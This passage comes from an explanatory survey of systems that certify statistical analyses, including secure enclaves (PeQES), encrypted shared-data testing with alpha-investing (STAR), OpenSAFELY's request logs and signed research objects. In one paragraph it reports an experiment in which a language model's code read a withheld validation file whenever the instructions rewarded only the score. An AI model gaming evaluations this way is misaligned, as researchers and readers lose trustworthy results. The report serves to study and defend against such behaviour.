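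ElephantDP prevents this with a small network of enclaves on other machines, which stores a hash of the latest state and its version number. The main enclave computes an answer, saves it with the reduced budget, registers the new state with the network, and only then releases the answer. If it crashes, its replacement sends the saved answer again instead of computing a new one. If two copies of the enclave submit competing updates, the network accepts one and the other copy shuts down. Queries took 1.1 to 3.2 times as long as on an unprotected system. In PeQES the budget would be a single run, and the enclave would have to register the study as closed, together with its result, before the researcher saw anything.

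*Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google system in which phones upload data with a policy that can limit a program to reading it once. A service inside a TEE holds the decryption keys and the record of past use in the same memory, so an operator who restarts the service to wipe the record also wipes the keys. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes the production version, which copies the keys and the record across a group of TEEs so that the data is not lost if one machine fails.

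Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) extended this to arbitrary Python programs in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*. Google publishes the policy, which contains the program itself, in a transparency log. The program can release a readable result only by updating the record of use in the same step. If it trains a model for 1,000 rounds, releases a version every ten rounds and crashes during round 206, it may resume only from the end of one of rounds 200 to 205. Resuming from an earlier round could release a second, different version of a result that is already out. Google has trained language models for its Android keyboard this way, one of them on 17.8 million uploads.

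Strict limits on reuse are therefore practical at a much larger scale than a psychology survey. But Google built its system to prove privacy, and the operator can pass unpublished parameters to the running program. This is harmless for privacy if the program adds the right amount of noise, but in a committed experiment those parameters could include the random seed or the learning rate. The program would have to reject them or record them with the result.

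### The cost in time

Meißner and colleagues timed PeQES on a desktop processor with synthetic answers to a short personality questionnaire. Handling one submission took 29.7 milliseconds on average, compared with 15.8 without the enclave and encryption, a difference no participant would notice. Analyzing 10,000 responses took 72.4 seconds, 15.7 times as long as the 4.6 seconds it took without the enclave. The team considers the slowdown negligible because the analysis script runs only once.

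That is reasonable for a survey. At the same slowdown, a week of model training would take more than three months, but the figure comes from a JavaScript interpreter running on an older SGX chip, so it is a poor estimate of the slowdown for training on the confidential virtual machines Google uses.

### Invented participants and flawed scripts

The researcher can't read or change participants' answers but can add invented ones. The threat model assumes that participants are honest and relies on an outside login service to prevent repeat participation. Suppose two groups of 100 people give the same average answer, 3 on a five-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1. If the researcher adds ten invented people who answer 5 to one group and ten who answer 1 to the other, the averages become 3.18 and 2.82, and a t-test gives p of about 0.02. The enclave would run the approved script on these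 answers and sign the result.

Meißner and colleagues name participant management as their next step. Their follow-up project at Ulm University, *PePER* (2021–2022), extended the groundwork for the platform, focusing on participant management and data reuse. It led to *PrePaMS* (Meißner, Kargl and colleagues, 2025), a system that checks whether people qualify for a study and pays them without revealing who they are. PrePaMS does not collect the answers itself, so it would need to work alongside a platform such as PeQES. It would keep out fake participants only if someone reliable checked that each account belonged to a real person.

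The ethics board also has to review the script, which Meißner and colleagues call the hardest part to verify. A malicious script could hide one person's answers in the last decimal places of a reported average, or attack the interpreter that runs it and break into the enclave. Many boards have no experience reviewing code. Meißner and colleagues suggest replacing JavaScript with a restricted language made of statistical building blocks that experts have audited. Scripts in such a language would be easier to review, but it would allow fewer kinds of analysis.

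An enclave can also certify honest mistakes. The questionnaire measures each trait with two questions, and the paper's sample script enters a respondent's two answers into the t-test as if they came from two people. This overstates the amount of evidence. If the two answers correlate at 0.5, a test that should give a false positive 5% of the time gives one about 11% of the time. The mistake did no harm in a speed test on synthetic data, but in a real study the enclave would have certified the inflated result.

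The design also assumes that nobody can break into the enclave by attacking the chip. Anyone who extracted the study key could decrypt every answer and sign any result.

### Giving up exploration

Meißner and colleagues expect researchers to be sceptical of a platform that collects answers but returns only the output of a fixed script, since it prevents them from looking through the data for surprises or adjusting the analysis when the answers are unexpected. The team suggests that researchers explore before the main study, using pilot studies to develop hypotheses and test their questions, and use PeQES only for the larger study that tests the hypothesis. The pilots leave no record on the platform, but this does not undermine the final p-value as long as the main study uses new participants.

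The team also recommends testing the script on synthetic answers before registration. This catches crashes and many coding errors, but how well it works depends on how closely the synthetic answers resemble real ones. If a generator draws the two answers for each trait independently, the double counting in the sample script doesn't produce extra false positives, so the test misses it.

The script can be written in advance to handle some problems, such as by removing careless responses under a stated rule or stopping if the answers do not follow the distribution that the test assumes. An unforeseen problem is harder to fix, since a script that fails on one malformed answer may already have used up its only run. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*, which concerns cloud applications in general, proposes a system that can return to an earlier state if a policy authorizes it, and that keeps an auditable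 record. For an experiment, readers could then see that a second run took place and why.

Deleting the answers after one run of the script also prevents other scientists from using them. Meißner and colleagues would like to allow further studies on the same answers if the board approves and the participants have agreed. Readers would then again need to know how many tests were run.

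## A shared dataset on which every statistical test is logged (STAR)

Teams that share a dataset cannot all be limited to one analysis, so readers need to know how many tests the teams have run in total. STAR lets approved researchers run as many statistical tests as they like and publishes the result of each one. Servan-Schreiber, Kraska and colleagues first called the system Custodes, in *CUSTODES* (2019), and renamed it STAR in a later version of the paper.

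The motivating example for STAR is MIMIC-III, a public collection of health records from about 40,000 critical-care patients. A team that runs ten tests on it can correct for those ten, but doesn't know what tests other teams have run. Preregistration helps little here because the records existed before anyone wrote a plan, and readers can't tell whether the planners had already looked at them.

### Why researchers cannot hold the data

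Anyone with a readable copy of the data can run tests in private and report only the ones that worked. A system that counts every test must therefore withhold the data and give researchers only results.

The service has to make every query public as well as withhold the data. Servan-Schreiber pointed out in *Cryptographically Certified Hypothesis Testing* (2018), an undergraduate thesis on the same system, that researchers could keep querying a service that returns only test results until they got a significant one, then leave the earlier queries out of the paper.

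Servan-Schreiber and colleagues rejected three simpler ways to build such a service, including a trusted authority and a secure enclave. A trusted authority, such as the data's owner, could run the tests on request. Researchers would depend on that one party to keep the data secret, log every test and treat everyone alike, and it would have to run the service for as long as anyone used the data. With a secure enclave, as in PeQES, researchers would instead have to trust the chip and its manufacturer.

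In multi-party computation, several parties jointly calculate a result from data that none of them can read. Used alone, it needs neither a single authority nor special hardware, but it is slow because the parties have to exchange messages for every multiplication. An early version of the system worked this way, and a t-test on 10,000 rows took 47,615 joint multiplications.

### From encrypted data to a logged result

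STAR avoids most of this traffic by using homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data that give the same results, once decrypted, as calculations on the original data. Its encryption scheme supports addition and multiplication but not division, so the researcher does most of the calculation alone and the servers do only the division together.

1. The data owner encrypts each value separately and publishes the encrypted dataset. Several servers, run for instance by different universities, each hold one share of the decryption key. The owner also publishes the number of rows and a description of each column, such as "age, 0 to 110", so that researchers can form hypotheses. The owner can then go offline.
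2. A researcher chooses a test and calculates as much of it as possible on the encrypted data. For a t-test that compares two columns of k values, the square of the test statistic is t² = k(x̄ − ȳ)² / (s_x² + s_y²), where x̄ and ȳ are the columns' means and s_x² and s_y² their variances. Additions and multiplications are enough to get the numerator and the denominator, both still encrypted.
3. The servers divide one by the other through multi-party computation and together reveal the quotient, from which anyone can work out the p-value.
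4. The servers add the result to a transparency log, a public record from which nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. The entry's position in the log, the test and the result together form a certificate that the researcher can cite in a paper.
5. A reader repeats the researcher's calculation on the published encrypted data, checks it against the log, and corrects for all the tests that came before.

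The certificate shows that a specific test on a specific dataset gave a specific result, without a trusted chip or attestation. The log is complete because the servers control the key, and nobody can learn a result unless they decrypt it. But a researcher could submit one patient's encrypted age and call it the numerator of a t-test. A reader who repeated the calculation would notice only after the age had been revealed, so the servers should repeat the calculation themselves before decrypting.

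### An error budget for a sequence of tests

Dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests, a simple correction for multiple testing, doesn't work for a shared dataset because nobody knows how many tests are still to come. STAR instead uses alpha-investing, a procedure that Foster and Stine published in 2008. Each test risks part of a budget of permitted error, called wealth. The test uses up that part if it finds nothing and increases the wealth if it makes a discovery. STAR takes its rule for setting the amount at risk from *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (2016), which notes that testing has to stop if the wealth reaches zero.

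*Generalized Alpha Investing* (2013) gives the update formula:

W(0) = αη

W(j) = W(j−1) − (1 − R_j) · α_j/(1 − α_j) + R_j · ω

Here W(j) is the wealth after test j, and ω is the return, which can be at most α. Test j makes a discovery if its p-value is at most α_j, and R_j is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The procedure keeps E[V] / (E[R] + η) at or below α, where E[V] is the expected number of false discoveries and E[R] that of all discoveries. The constant η matters mainly when there are few discoveries. With η = 1 − α, a dataset with no real effects yields at most α false discoveries on average, however many tests researchers run.

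Suppose α is 0.05, η is 0.95, the return is 0.05, and every test stakes half the current wealth:

| Test | Wealth before | Threshold | p-value | Discovery? | Wealth after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0475 | 0.0232 | 0.030 | No | 0.0238 |
| 2 | 0.0238 | 0.0117 | 0.004 | Yes | 0.0738 |
| 3 | 0.0738 | 0.0356 | 0.030 | Yes | 0.1238 |
| 4 | 0.1238 | 0.0583 | 0.400 | No | 0.0619 |

A p-value of 0.03 fails on the first test but passes on the third, because the discovery in between has refilled the budget. A researcher could game this by first testing 20 facts that everyone knows, such as that taller patients weigh more, and earning 0.05 for each. The next test would then pass with any p-value up to 0.34. The formal guarantee still holds, since one false discovery among 21 is less than 5%, but the researcher may write about only the false one. A reader of the log would at least see the 20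 trivial tests.

Failures have the opposite effect, leaving later researchers with a stricter threshold. If the first five tests find nothing, the sixth needs a p-value below about 0.0007. According to *Cost-aware Generalized α-investing for Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2022), testing ends after a finite number of steps if nearly all the hypotheses are false or the tests have almost no chance of detecting a real effect. An AI agent that tests every idea it can generate could use up a shared budget without intending harm.

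Servan-Schreiber and colleagues tried the procedure on artificial datasets, with 64 tests on each. The average share of false discoveries stayed within the 5% limit even when every hypothesis was false. The budget never ran out, though it shrank quickly when most hypotheses were false.

This protection also makes real effects harder to detect. In *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, Sargsyan (2025) simulated a much longer sequence of 2,000 tests by an automated research system, with a real effect behind one hypothesis in ten. With a fixed threshold of 0.05, 41% of the discoveries were false, and the system detected 64% of the real effects. With LORD, a procedure related to alpha-investing, only 1.1% of the discoveries were false, but the system detected only 29% of the real effects.

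### Four tests and what they cost

STAR supports four tests: Student's t-test, which compares two means; the ANOVA F-test, which compares several; Pearson's test for a correlation between two quantities; and the chi-squared test for categorical data. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues timed them on datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 rows with three to five servers. One setup had all the servers in a single data center in South Carolina, and the others used sites as far apart as Oregon, Germany, Brazil and Japan.

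Encrypting a dataset took less than 32 minutes and is needed only once. A test took between a few seconds and about nine minutes, several orders of magnitude longer than on unencrypted data. That is tolerable for researchers who run a few tests a day. The machine for the researcher's share of the work cost about $915 a month to rent, and each server about $110. The servers did little more than division, but their part still took a significant fraction of the time, so the team concludes that doing the whole test by multi-party computation would be impractical.

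The encryption library did not support shared decryption, so the team simulated that step in the prototype with a single key. The timings therefore indicate how fast such a system could run, but the prototype does not show that decrypting the data requires more than one server.

The four tests cover many questions about columns in a table, such as whether patients on one drug have lower blood pressure, but they don't cover whether an agent's new classifier is more accurate. To measure accuracy on withheld examples, STAR would have to run the entire classifier on encrypted data, which takes far more computation than a t-test.

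### Hypotheses that depend on earlier results

Readers can count the tests in a complete log, but the right correction also depends on how researchers chose them. Alpha-investing assumes that a test of a false hypothesis has no more than its stated chance of a false positive, regardless of earlier results. This is true if each test uses new data, but it can fail when researchers choose a hypothesis because of an earlier result on the same rows. Suppose the patients who died in a sample happened to have slightly high blood pressure, and a logged test of this association fell just short of significance. A researcher who then tests a closely related measurement on the same patients is more likely to get a false positive because of the same chance pattern.

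Sargsyan deals with this by giving each hypothesis its own portion of the withheld data, fixed before testing begins, whereas STAR runs every test on the whole dataset. With 50 hypotheses, each of Sargsyan's tests gets about a fiftieth of the rows, so it can detect only large effects.

A researcher might use published statistics to predict which untried tests will succeed. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggest that STAR can reduce this problem by revealing only whether a result is significant. Alpha-investing still works because it needs only that information, not the p-value. Servan-Schreiber's thesis also proposes adding random noise to the results, as ElephantDP does.

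Yet a series of verdicts also carries information. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, study AI agents that repeatedly modify a system and test each version on the same benchmark. Their method, REUSE, tells the agent only whether it has accepted a change, and divides the permitted error among all the sequences of verdicts that could have occurred. If the agent proposes one change at a time, then test number t, after p accepted changes, receives an error budget of

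δ = α / [t(t+1) · (p+1)(p+2) · C(t−1, p)]

where C(t−1, p) is the number of ways in which p acceptances could fall among the earlier tests. For α = 0.05, the tenth test after three acceptances has a budget of about 0.0000003. REUSE promises more than alpha-investing does, namely a 95% chance that every accepted change is a real improvement, so the two thresholds are not directly comparable. Still, the figure shows how much evidence a strict guarantee can demand when an agent keeps returning to the same data.

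Sun and colleagues had a language model propose changes to a classifier over 200 rounds and checked the accepted changes on 50,000 separate examples. Up to 20.7% of the changes accepted under selection rules modeled on current self-improving systems brought no improvement. REUSE accepted no such changes and still matched the best final accuracy to within 0.04 percentage points. A simple correction that divided the 5% evenly among all possible tests and ignored adaptation also accepted no useless changes, but it missed most of the possible gain when the benchmark was small. The experiment is good evidence against selecting changes without a correction, but weak evidence that adaptation alone does much damage. Sun and colleagues also cite studies in which reused benchmarks misled researchers less than the worst-case theory predicts.

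### Who has to be honest

STAR depends on the data owner not colluding with researchers. The owner has a readable copy and could test it privately or pass it to a friend, and the log would still look complete. The owner could also encrypt the same data twice and register the copies as separate datasets, each with its own short log and fresh budget. Trusting the owner may be reasonable when a hospital releases records for outsiders to study, but not when an agent gathers its own experimental results, because the owner and the researcher are then the same party. PeQES has no such owner, because only its enclave can read the answers.

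At least one server must also be honest, because if all of them pooled their shares of the key, they could decrypt the whole dataset and log nothing. One honest server can prevent this only if decryption needs every share, in which case one server going offline can stop all testing. In the early version of the system, any two of the three servers could decrypt, so the service could survive the loss of one, but two dishonest servers could read the data in secret.

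False identities do less harm. Researchers sign their requests with personal keys, and the servers can limit how many tests each researcher runs per day. An agent with ten identities, or ten researchers working together, would get ten allowances. They could not hide a test, because STAR keeps one log per dataset and counts every entry against the same budget, but they could use up that budget before others could run their tests. Pooled identities would be a more serious threat if readers corrected separately for each researcher, since each new identity would then bring a new budget.

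### Exploration data and validation data

If all the data are encrypted, nobody can plot them, look for recording errors or notice unexpected patterns. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues therefore suggest that owners publish part of a dataset for exploration and encrypt only the rest, for validation. An owner with 40,000 patient records might publish 30,000 and encrypt the other 10,000.

Only tests on the validation data have to go through STAR. Researchers can analyze the exploration data freely, because a lucky pattern in one random part of a dataset has no tendency to recur in the other. If an agent tries 20 analyses of a worthless idea on the exploration data and takes the best one to the validation data, its chance of a false positive there is 5%, not 64%.

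The drawback is a smaller sample for the test that counts. An effect three standard errors from zero in all 40,000 records has a p-value of about 0.003. In a random 10,000 of them, the same effect would on average be only 1.5 standard errors from zero, with a p-value of about 0.13.

The split protects against chance patterns but not against every error. If the hospital recorded a measurement badly, both parts contain the same mistake, and a false pattern may pass validation. Like PeQES, STAR would certify the output of an unsound test. Sargsyan tested five proposed improvements to a classifier. A test that counted overlapping samples as independent gave three of them p-values below 0.0001, where a valid test gave values between 0.125 and 1. Exploration data can help researchers notice such problems, for example that some patients appear in several rows.

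An agent must also have no other way to access the validation data. Sargsyan asked the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write analysis code and told it where the validation file was. When the instructions rewarded only a high validation score and encouraged the use of any accessible test data, every working program read the file. With ordinary instructions, none tried to read it. Sargsyan then ran the same programs in a sandbox that didn't contain the file, and every attempt to read it failed.

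Sandboxes and encryption cannot withhold data that are already public. One dataset in this experiment comes bundled with a popular software library, so a program could have rebuilt the validation data without opening the file, although none did. Researchers also already have the MIMIC-III records, so a withheld validation set would have to come from new patients.

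## Records kept by the institution that runs the machine (OpenSAFELY and Transparency Certified)

STAR can't withhold records that researchers already have on their own computers. OpenSAFELY, a platform for analyzing English health records, never gives researchers the records and instead has them send their code to the data centers that store them. A public website lists every request to run the code. This list resembles STAR's log of tests, but OpenSAFELY doesn't use calculation on encrypted data or attestation, so readers have to trust the institutions that run the machines.

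The Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford builds the software, and NHS England, the body that leads the health service, approves projects and funds the platform. Family doctors' records stay with TPP and Optum, the two companies that already store them, and the platform links them to data on hospital visits and deaths.

### From dummy data to a released table

1. The researcher writes code that selects patients and analyzes them, and tests it on dummy data, which are randomly generated records with the same structure as the real ones.
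2. The researcher uploads the code to GitHub, a code-hosting site on which each saved version, or commit, has its own hash. One file divides the pipeline into named actions and labels each output by how sensitive it is.
3. The researcher requests one or more actions. The platform packs the code into a container, runs it in the data center, and publishes who asked for what, when, and from which commit.
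4. The researcher logs in to a secure environment to read the resulting tables, graphs and error messages. Files about individual patients stay out of reach.
5. Before a file can leave this environment, two trained people check that it could not identify anyone. They finish most requests within seven days.

The checkers protect privacy but don't assess statistical rigor, so they would have no reason to refuse a researcher who ran 20 analyses and asked to release only the significant one.

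By June 2026, OpenSAFELY's request numbers had passed 26,000, and more than 25 organizations had used the platform. It began with COVID-19 research, but according to OpenSAFELY, the government issued legal directions in 2025 that allow studies of any health topic. As of January 2026, researchers could not use Optum's records because Optum and NHS England had not agreed on funding. TPP's records remained available, and the Bennett Institute's *How (and why) we work with patient-level data in OpenSAFELY* (2026) still offered users practical tips in November.

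OpenSAFELY's *Policies for researchers* bars language models and several other machine-learning methods that the disclosure checks do not support, unless a researcher gets exceptional permission. An agent that wanted to train a neural network on the records would probably need another platform.

### One project's entries

A study of how the pandemic affected people with rheumatoid arthritis shows how much an outsider can learn from the log. The approved plan, in OpenSAFELY's *Project #112*, was to measure blood monitoring, outpatient appointments, hospital admissions and deaths from March 2018 to April 2022.

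OpenSAFELY's *Logs* list seven requests from this project on 16 August 2022, two of which failed. They also list eleven requests over three days in September, with three failures, and ten over five days in January 2023, with four failures.

Each request also has its own page, with the commit, the pipeline file, the running time and any error. The earliest of these pages, OpenSAFELY's *Job request* 9108, records a run that the researcher cancelled after six minutes. Another request failed after almost 31 hours. An administrator stopped request 13040 after 33 minutes, so the operator can intervene and publishes at least some interventions.

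The project successfully ran its script for analyzing outpatient appointments in an early request, in request 10912 on 17 August 2022, and in request 13449, each time from a different commit. A commit covers the whole project, so the script may not have changed every time, but readers can compare the versions.

The pipeline files also record changes to the plan. In request 10912, the third objective, whose files are labelled "monitor", was still active. By request 13040, it was "on hold", and the last month of the outpatient analysis had changed from April to March 2022.

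*Outpatient hospital attendances in people with rheumatoid arthritis during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Costello, Parker and colleagues, October 2025) reports on outpatient appointments rather than all four outcomes in the plan. It also follows English patients until November 2023, well past the planned end, and adds data from Scotland and Wales. Such changes have ordinary reasons. For example, the team chose April 2019 as the starting date because all three countries had data from then on.

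The repeated runs also don't cast much doubt on the main finding. Among 145,065 people in England, the share who attended a rheumatology appointment in a given month fell from an average of 14% before the pandemic to 11% in August 2022. The standard error of a monthly share in a group that large is about 0.1 percentage points, so picking the most favorable of 20 runs could not produce a three-point fall. The log would matter far more for a result that was barely statistically significant.

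OpenSAFELY's log also covers only part of the paper. The Scottish and Welsh analyses ran on other secure services, so the log does not record how many attempts those teams made.

### What the log leaves out

A reader would have to go through the code to count the tests run on OpenSAFELY, because its *Event log* lists requests, and one request can contain hundreds of jobs. For 4 to 12 September 2025, the log lists 25 requests, of which 13 had succeeded, 11 had failed and one was still running. The running request contained 896 jobs. One of the failed requests had completed 222 of its 224 jobs, so a researcher may have seen many results from a run marked as a failure.

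Even then, the reader would not know how all the tests came out. STAR publishes every result, but OpenSAFELY does not publish all preliminary results by default. Its data access policy explains that small differences between successive tables could help someone identify a patient, and that people might misread early findings. A reader may know that a project ran 20 analyses but see only one p-value.

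OpenSAFELY doesn't limit repeated runs either. The Bennett Institute argues that dummy data encourage researchers to start from a hypothesis and discourage changes partway through a study. That is plausible, since researchers can't browse the real records, but they can read their results in the secure environment, edit the code and run it again. The commit fixes the code before each run, but the researcher may already have seen results from earlier runs. For a real preregistration, the researcher would have to publish the plan before the first request, and readers would have to check the later commits against it.

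Researchers may also keep code private while they develop it, for up to 12 months after they first run it on real data. During that time the commit's hash could serve as a cryptographic commitment to the code, but the request pages print only its first seven characters, which allow about 268 million combinations. A computer can search that many quickly, so unless the pages print the full hash, a determined researcher could prepare a second version of the code whose hash starts with the same seven characters.

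The data and the container are less fixed than the code. Most actions in the arthritis project specify the "latest" version of the platform's software, a label that usually moves with each release. The request pages give no hash of the data, and according to OpenSAFELY's *Security*, TPP refreshes the doctors' records weekly. The same commit could therefore give a different result a month later, and a reader could not tell from the log whether the records or the software had changed.

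### Staff who can bypass the pipeline

OpenSAFELY's *User, project, and organisation Event Logs added* (2023) describes the log as a complete list of job requests, but a few people can access the data without making a job request.

Under the platform's data access policy, a small number of platform developers can directly query the pseudonymized records, which omit names and addresses but still describe individuals. Specialists who prepare datasets can do so with specific approval. They may need this access to investigate a fault they can't diagnose from outside, or to learn how a new dataset is organized. The policy forbids them to extract patient data or study outputs. The platform logs their access and database operations, but the policy does not commit it to publishing those logs.

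Developers may also change a study's code and rerun its pipeline to fix a technical problem, even if they are not named as researchers on the project. A preview version of a separate OpenSAFELY policy for developers allows custom code to run on patient data outside the standard pipelines if staff publish the code and log every operation.

This is more access than OpenSAFELY suggests in its short public summary, where it promises that only the owners of the data centers can access the data. The detailed policy is the better guide, and OpenSAFELY deserves credit for publishing it.

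None of this is evidence of misuse, but the Bennett Institute also conducts research on the platform, and its projects account for many entries in the September 2025 log. For those studies, the team that keeps the record and the team with an interest in the result belong to the same institute. OpenSAFELY describes no signature or chain of hashes that would expose a deleted entry, so readers could notice a deletion only if they had kept their own copy of the log.

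### A signed research object

Transparency Certified (TRACE), an academic project, asks the owners of the computers that researchers use to record and sign each computation, rather than letting researchers vouch for themselves. This produces a signed file of the operator's statement that anyone can check without visiting the operator's website.

Li, McPhillips and colleagues (2025), in *TROV*, set out the vocabulary for these records. The system that runs the code first lists every file the code can access, with its hash. It runs the code, lists the files again and compares the two lists. The result is a signed research object, which contains:

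- the hashes and locations of the data, scripts, parameter files and programs, before and after each step;
- a description of the steps and of the system that ran them;
- any conditions that the system enforced, such as cutting off the internet;
- one overall fingerprint, made by sorting the hashes of all the files and hashing the sorted list.

The object does not have to contain the files themselves. In the project's demonstration, a workflow downloads a drought dataset from a US government server, analyzes it and packs some of the files, but not the dataset, into an archive. Anyone who downloads the dataset from the same server can compare its hash with the one in the object. A reader who later gets permission to see confidential data can check them the same way.

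Comparing the files before and after a run shows which files are new, but not which inputs produced them. If a folder holds three datasets before the run and also a table of results afterwards, the script may have read any of the three. Li and colleagues therefore recommend splitting a workflow into several recorded steps, each with access to fewer files. The comparison also proves little if someone else can change the folder during the run, and the feature that prevents this is optional.

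### What the system declares about itself

Each system has a certificate, which contains its public key and a list of the conditions it can enforce. Every claim in a research object must rest on something in that certificate. Li and colleagues give the example of an object that claims to include all the input data. This claim rests partly on the run having had no internet access, so the code could not have fetched anything else. The certificate supports this by stating that the system can isolate a run from the internet.

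A reader can check that the claims are consistent with each other, but has to trust the operator about the isolation. The same declaration might mean that the system cut the connection automatically, monitored the run for network traffic, or merely confirmed that the user had switched the network off. Under Transparency Certified's specification, the "system" can even be a documented procedure that people carry out by hand.

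To check an object, a reader goes through four steps:

1. Hash the available files and compare the results with the hashes in the object.
2. Use the public key in the certificate to check the system's signature on the object.
3. Check a second signature, from an independent timestamp authority, which shows that the first signature existed by a given date.
4. Confirm that the certificate was valid on that date and that the declared capabilities support the claims in the object.

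The timestamp stops an operator from signing a record today and passing it off as last year's, but it doesn't show whether the record was true when the operator signed it.

### SIVACOR

SIVACOR, the project's reference implementation, has been available in a working version since at least June 2026, when *TRACE* (Vilhuber, 2026) presented it. A journal, university or research institution runs it. Authors submit their code and data, and SIVACOR runs the code in a controlled environment and returns a signed research object for them to send to a journal with their paper.

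The motivation comes from economics. The American Economic Association's data editor assessed 384 papers in 2025, and 62% of them used data with access restrictions. The editor's team obtained private access for 45% of these, so it could not examine the restricted data for about a third of all the papers. SIVACOR does not solve this problem, because authors can't upload data they aren't allowed to share. Vilhuber estimates that 20% to 40% of the association's submissions are suitable for SIVACOR.

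When data are restricted, the institution that holds them would sign the original run. Vilhuber reports that partners at central banks and the World Bank are building this capability. University clusters could also offer a dedicated queue whose jobs produce signed objects, which would help with computations too long for a journal to repeat. An agent that trains a classifier on such a cluster could get a signed record of its training script, data and score without special hardware.

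According to Vilhuber, the institution asserts only that it followed its process, not that the analysis is correct or the package complete. An object also doesn't show how many runs came before it, and SIVACOR invites authors to fix minor bugs and try again before they submit.

The vocabulary lets each system define its own capabilities, so an institution could go further and declare that it reports every run on a dataset. It could keep that promise only if it controlled all access to the data.

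### The operator's word or the chip's signature

Records kept by an independent operator are a good check on researchers, while attestation from a chip is mainly a check on the operator.

| What could go wrong | Operator's log or signature | Chip's attestation |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher alters the code or result after the run | Readers can detect it if the record fixes both | Readers can detect it if the report fixes both |
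| The researcher hides unfavorable runs | Readers can see them if the operator controls all access to the data and logs every run | Readers can't see them without a separate control on the data |
| The researcher invents the data | Unlikely if the institution collected the data itself | Readers can't detect it |
| The operator runs different code or changes the result | Readers can't detect it | Readers can detect it |
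| The operator's staff analyze the data privately | Only internal rules and logs discourage it | The TEE prevents it if nobody else can decrypt the data |
| Someone steals the signing key | The thief can forge records | The thief can forge attestations |

The second and third rows favor an institution such as OpenSAFELY. It sees every request to its machines, and its patient records come from doctors who were treating those patients, so a researcher cannot make them up. If the institution already holds the data, readers must already trust it to look after the data, and relying on it to keep an honest log requires little more trust.

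People can also do things that an enclave can't, such as judge whether a table might identify a patient, stop a job that has gone wrong, or permit a second run after a crash and record why.

Vilhuber argues that institutions have strong incentives to be honest because their signatures are worthless once they lose their reputation. The incentive works only if somebody can catch a false record, and outsiders rarely can when the data are confidential. It would be more credible if a second institution with access to the same data occasionally reran the analyses.

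The signer's independence matters just as much. Vilhuber notes that centers for restricted data have no stake in any particular paper. A university that signs records for its own researchers is less independent, because it benefits from their success. A company that runs its own AI agent on its own cluster is the least independent, because it is the researcher, the operator and the signer. A chip's signature is then much stronger evidence than the company's own.

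An institution could also run each job in a confidential virtual machine and attach the chip's attestation report to the signed research object. Readers would no longer have to trust the institution about which code ran, but they would still have to trust it about the number of runs.

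## Replication packages as containers in confidential virtual machines

Journals could also ask authors to obtain the chip's signature themselves. In *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia*, Jiasun Li (2025) proposes this as a replacement for the data editors at many economics and management journals, who check that a paper's replication package (its code and data) runs and gives the published results. After a journal accepts a paper, the author would run the package in a TEE on a commercial cloud and submit the attestation with the final manuscript. The journal or any reader could then check the attestation in milliseconds, without rerunning the code.

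Data editors are scarce and mostly unpaid, and journals often exempt papers whose data the authors can't share. A TEE could run the code on such data without showing the data to the journal. Unlike Transparency Certified, the scheme doesn't need an institution to vouch for the run. Li prefers cloud machines to the author's own, because an author who controls the hardware and firmware might manage to manipulate the evidence.

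### The *Management Science* trial

Li's team collected the replication packages of all 352 articles in volume 70 of *Management Science*. They recruited high-school students, none of whom had used a TEE before, as summer interns to run the packages on Intel TDX machines at Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. The students packed the code into containers where possible and worked through the articles in order of publication date. The March 2026 version of the paper covers the first batches, and the work continues.

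A run took 2.3 hours on average, and TDX typically added 7% to 12% compared with an ordinary virtual machine. Li puts the average cost at $1.80 per package on Google Cloud and $1.35 on Azure, plus 5 to 30 cents for storage. The reported rate of success on the first run is 68% on Google Cloud and 95% on Azure. But the paper also lists 34 individual runs, and these give different figures:

| | Google Cloud, as stated | Google Cloud, from the listed runs | Azure, as stated | Azure, from the listed runs |
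|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 68% | 75% (15 of 20) | 95% | 71% (10 of 14) |
| Average cost of a successful run | $1.80 | $2.05 | $1.35 | $0.91 |

Azure's success rate is much lower in the list than in the text, while Google Cloud's is slightly higher. The list therefore doesn't support Li's conclusion that packages succeed more often on Azure, although Azure is cheaper in both sets of figures. The text may include runs that the list omits, but its cost ranges exactly match the cheapest and most expensive runs in the list, which suggests that both describe the same runs. Either way, computing for a typical package costs a few dollars at most.

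The success rates may not hold for the rest of the volume. Of the 352 packages, 42% use R, but only four of the 25 successful runs are listed as using it, while more than half used Stata. Li also counts a run as successful if the package finishes without manual help, a weaker test than matching the published numbers.

The trial also did not test the scheme's main attraction. All the packages came from the journal's public website, and Li names missing access to proprietary data as one of the typical reasons for failure. The results cover cost, running time and completion, but not whether anyone verified an attestation, the step a journal would rely on.

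Li compares the cost with the $79 fee that *Management Science* has charged for each submission since August 2025 to fund its checks, and concludes that journals would save more than 99%. But that fee also has to pay for people's work, while Li's figure covers only computer time. Li leaves authors to build the container, find missing libraries and arrange licenses for SAS and MATLAB, and does not include the cost of their time.

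The trial is good evidence that beginners can run ordinary research code in a confidential virtual machine at little cost, but it shows much less about what the resulting attestation would prove.

### Tying the container to the chip's report

Li describes the attestation as tied to a hash of the exact code that ran, but a confidential virtual machine doesn't provide this by itself. The chip measures the virtual machine when it starts, before the author's container is loaded. *C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential workloads on a cluster, identifies this gap. Two authors who use the same operating system would get the same boot measurement, whatever their containers hold. If a journal stores the chip's report next to a hash of the package, nothing in the report links it to that package.

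Confidential Containers, an open-source project, supplies the missing connection. It works with Kubernetes, the standard software for running containers across many machines. Kubernetes starts containers in small groups called pods, and Confidential Containers gives each pod its own virtual machine. According to *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (2026), this takes about 2 GB of extra memory per pod, and the project leaves the container out of the measurement because measuring a large image would be prohibitively slow.

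The project instead measures a policy that names the permitted images. Confidential Containers' *Init-Data* describes the procedure:

1. The user writes a settings file, called init-data, which includes a policy listing the hash of each image that may run.
2. When the virtual machine starts, the host writes the hash of this file into a register that the chip includes in its reports.
3. Software inside the virtual machine hashes the file it has received and compares the result with the register. If the two differ, the pod does not start.
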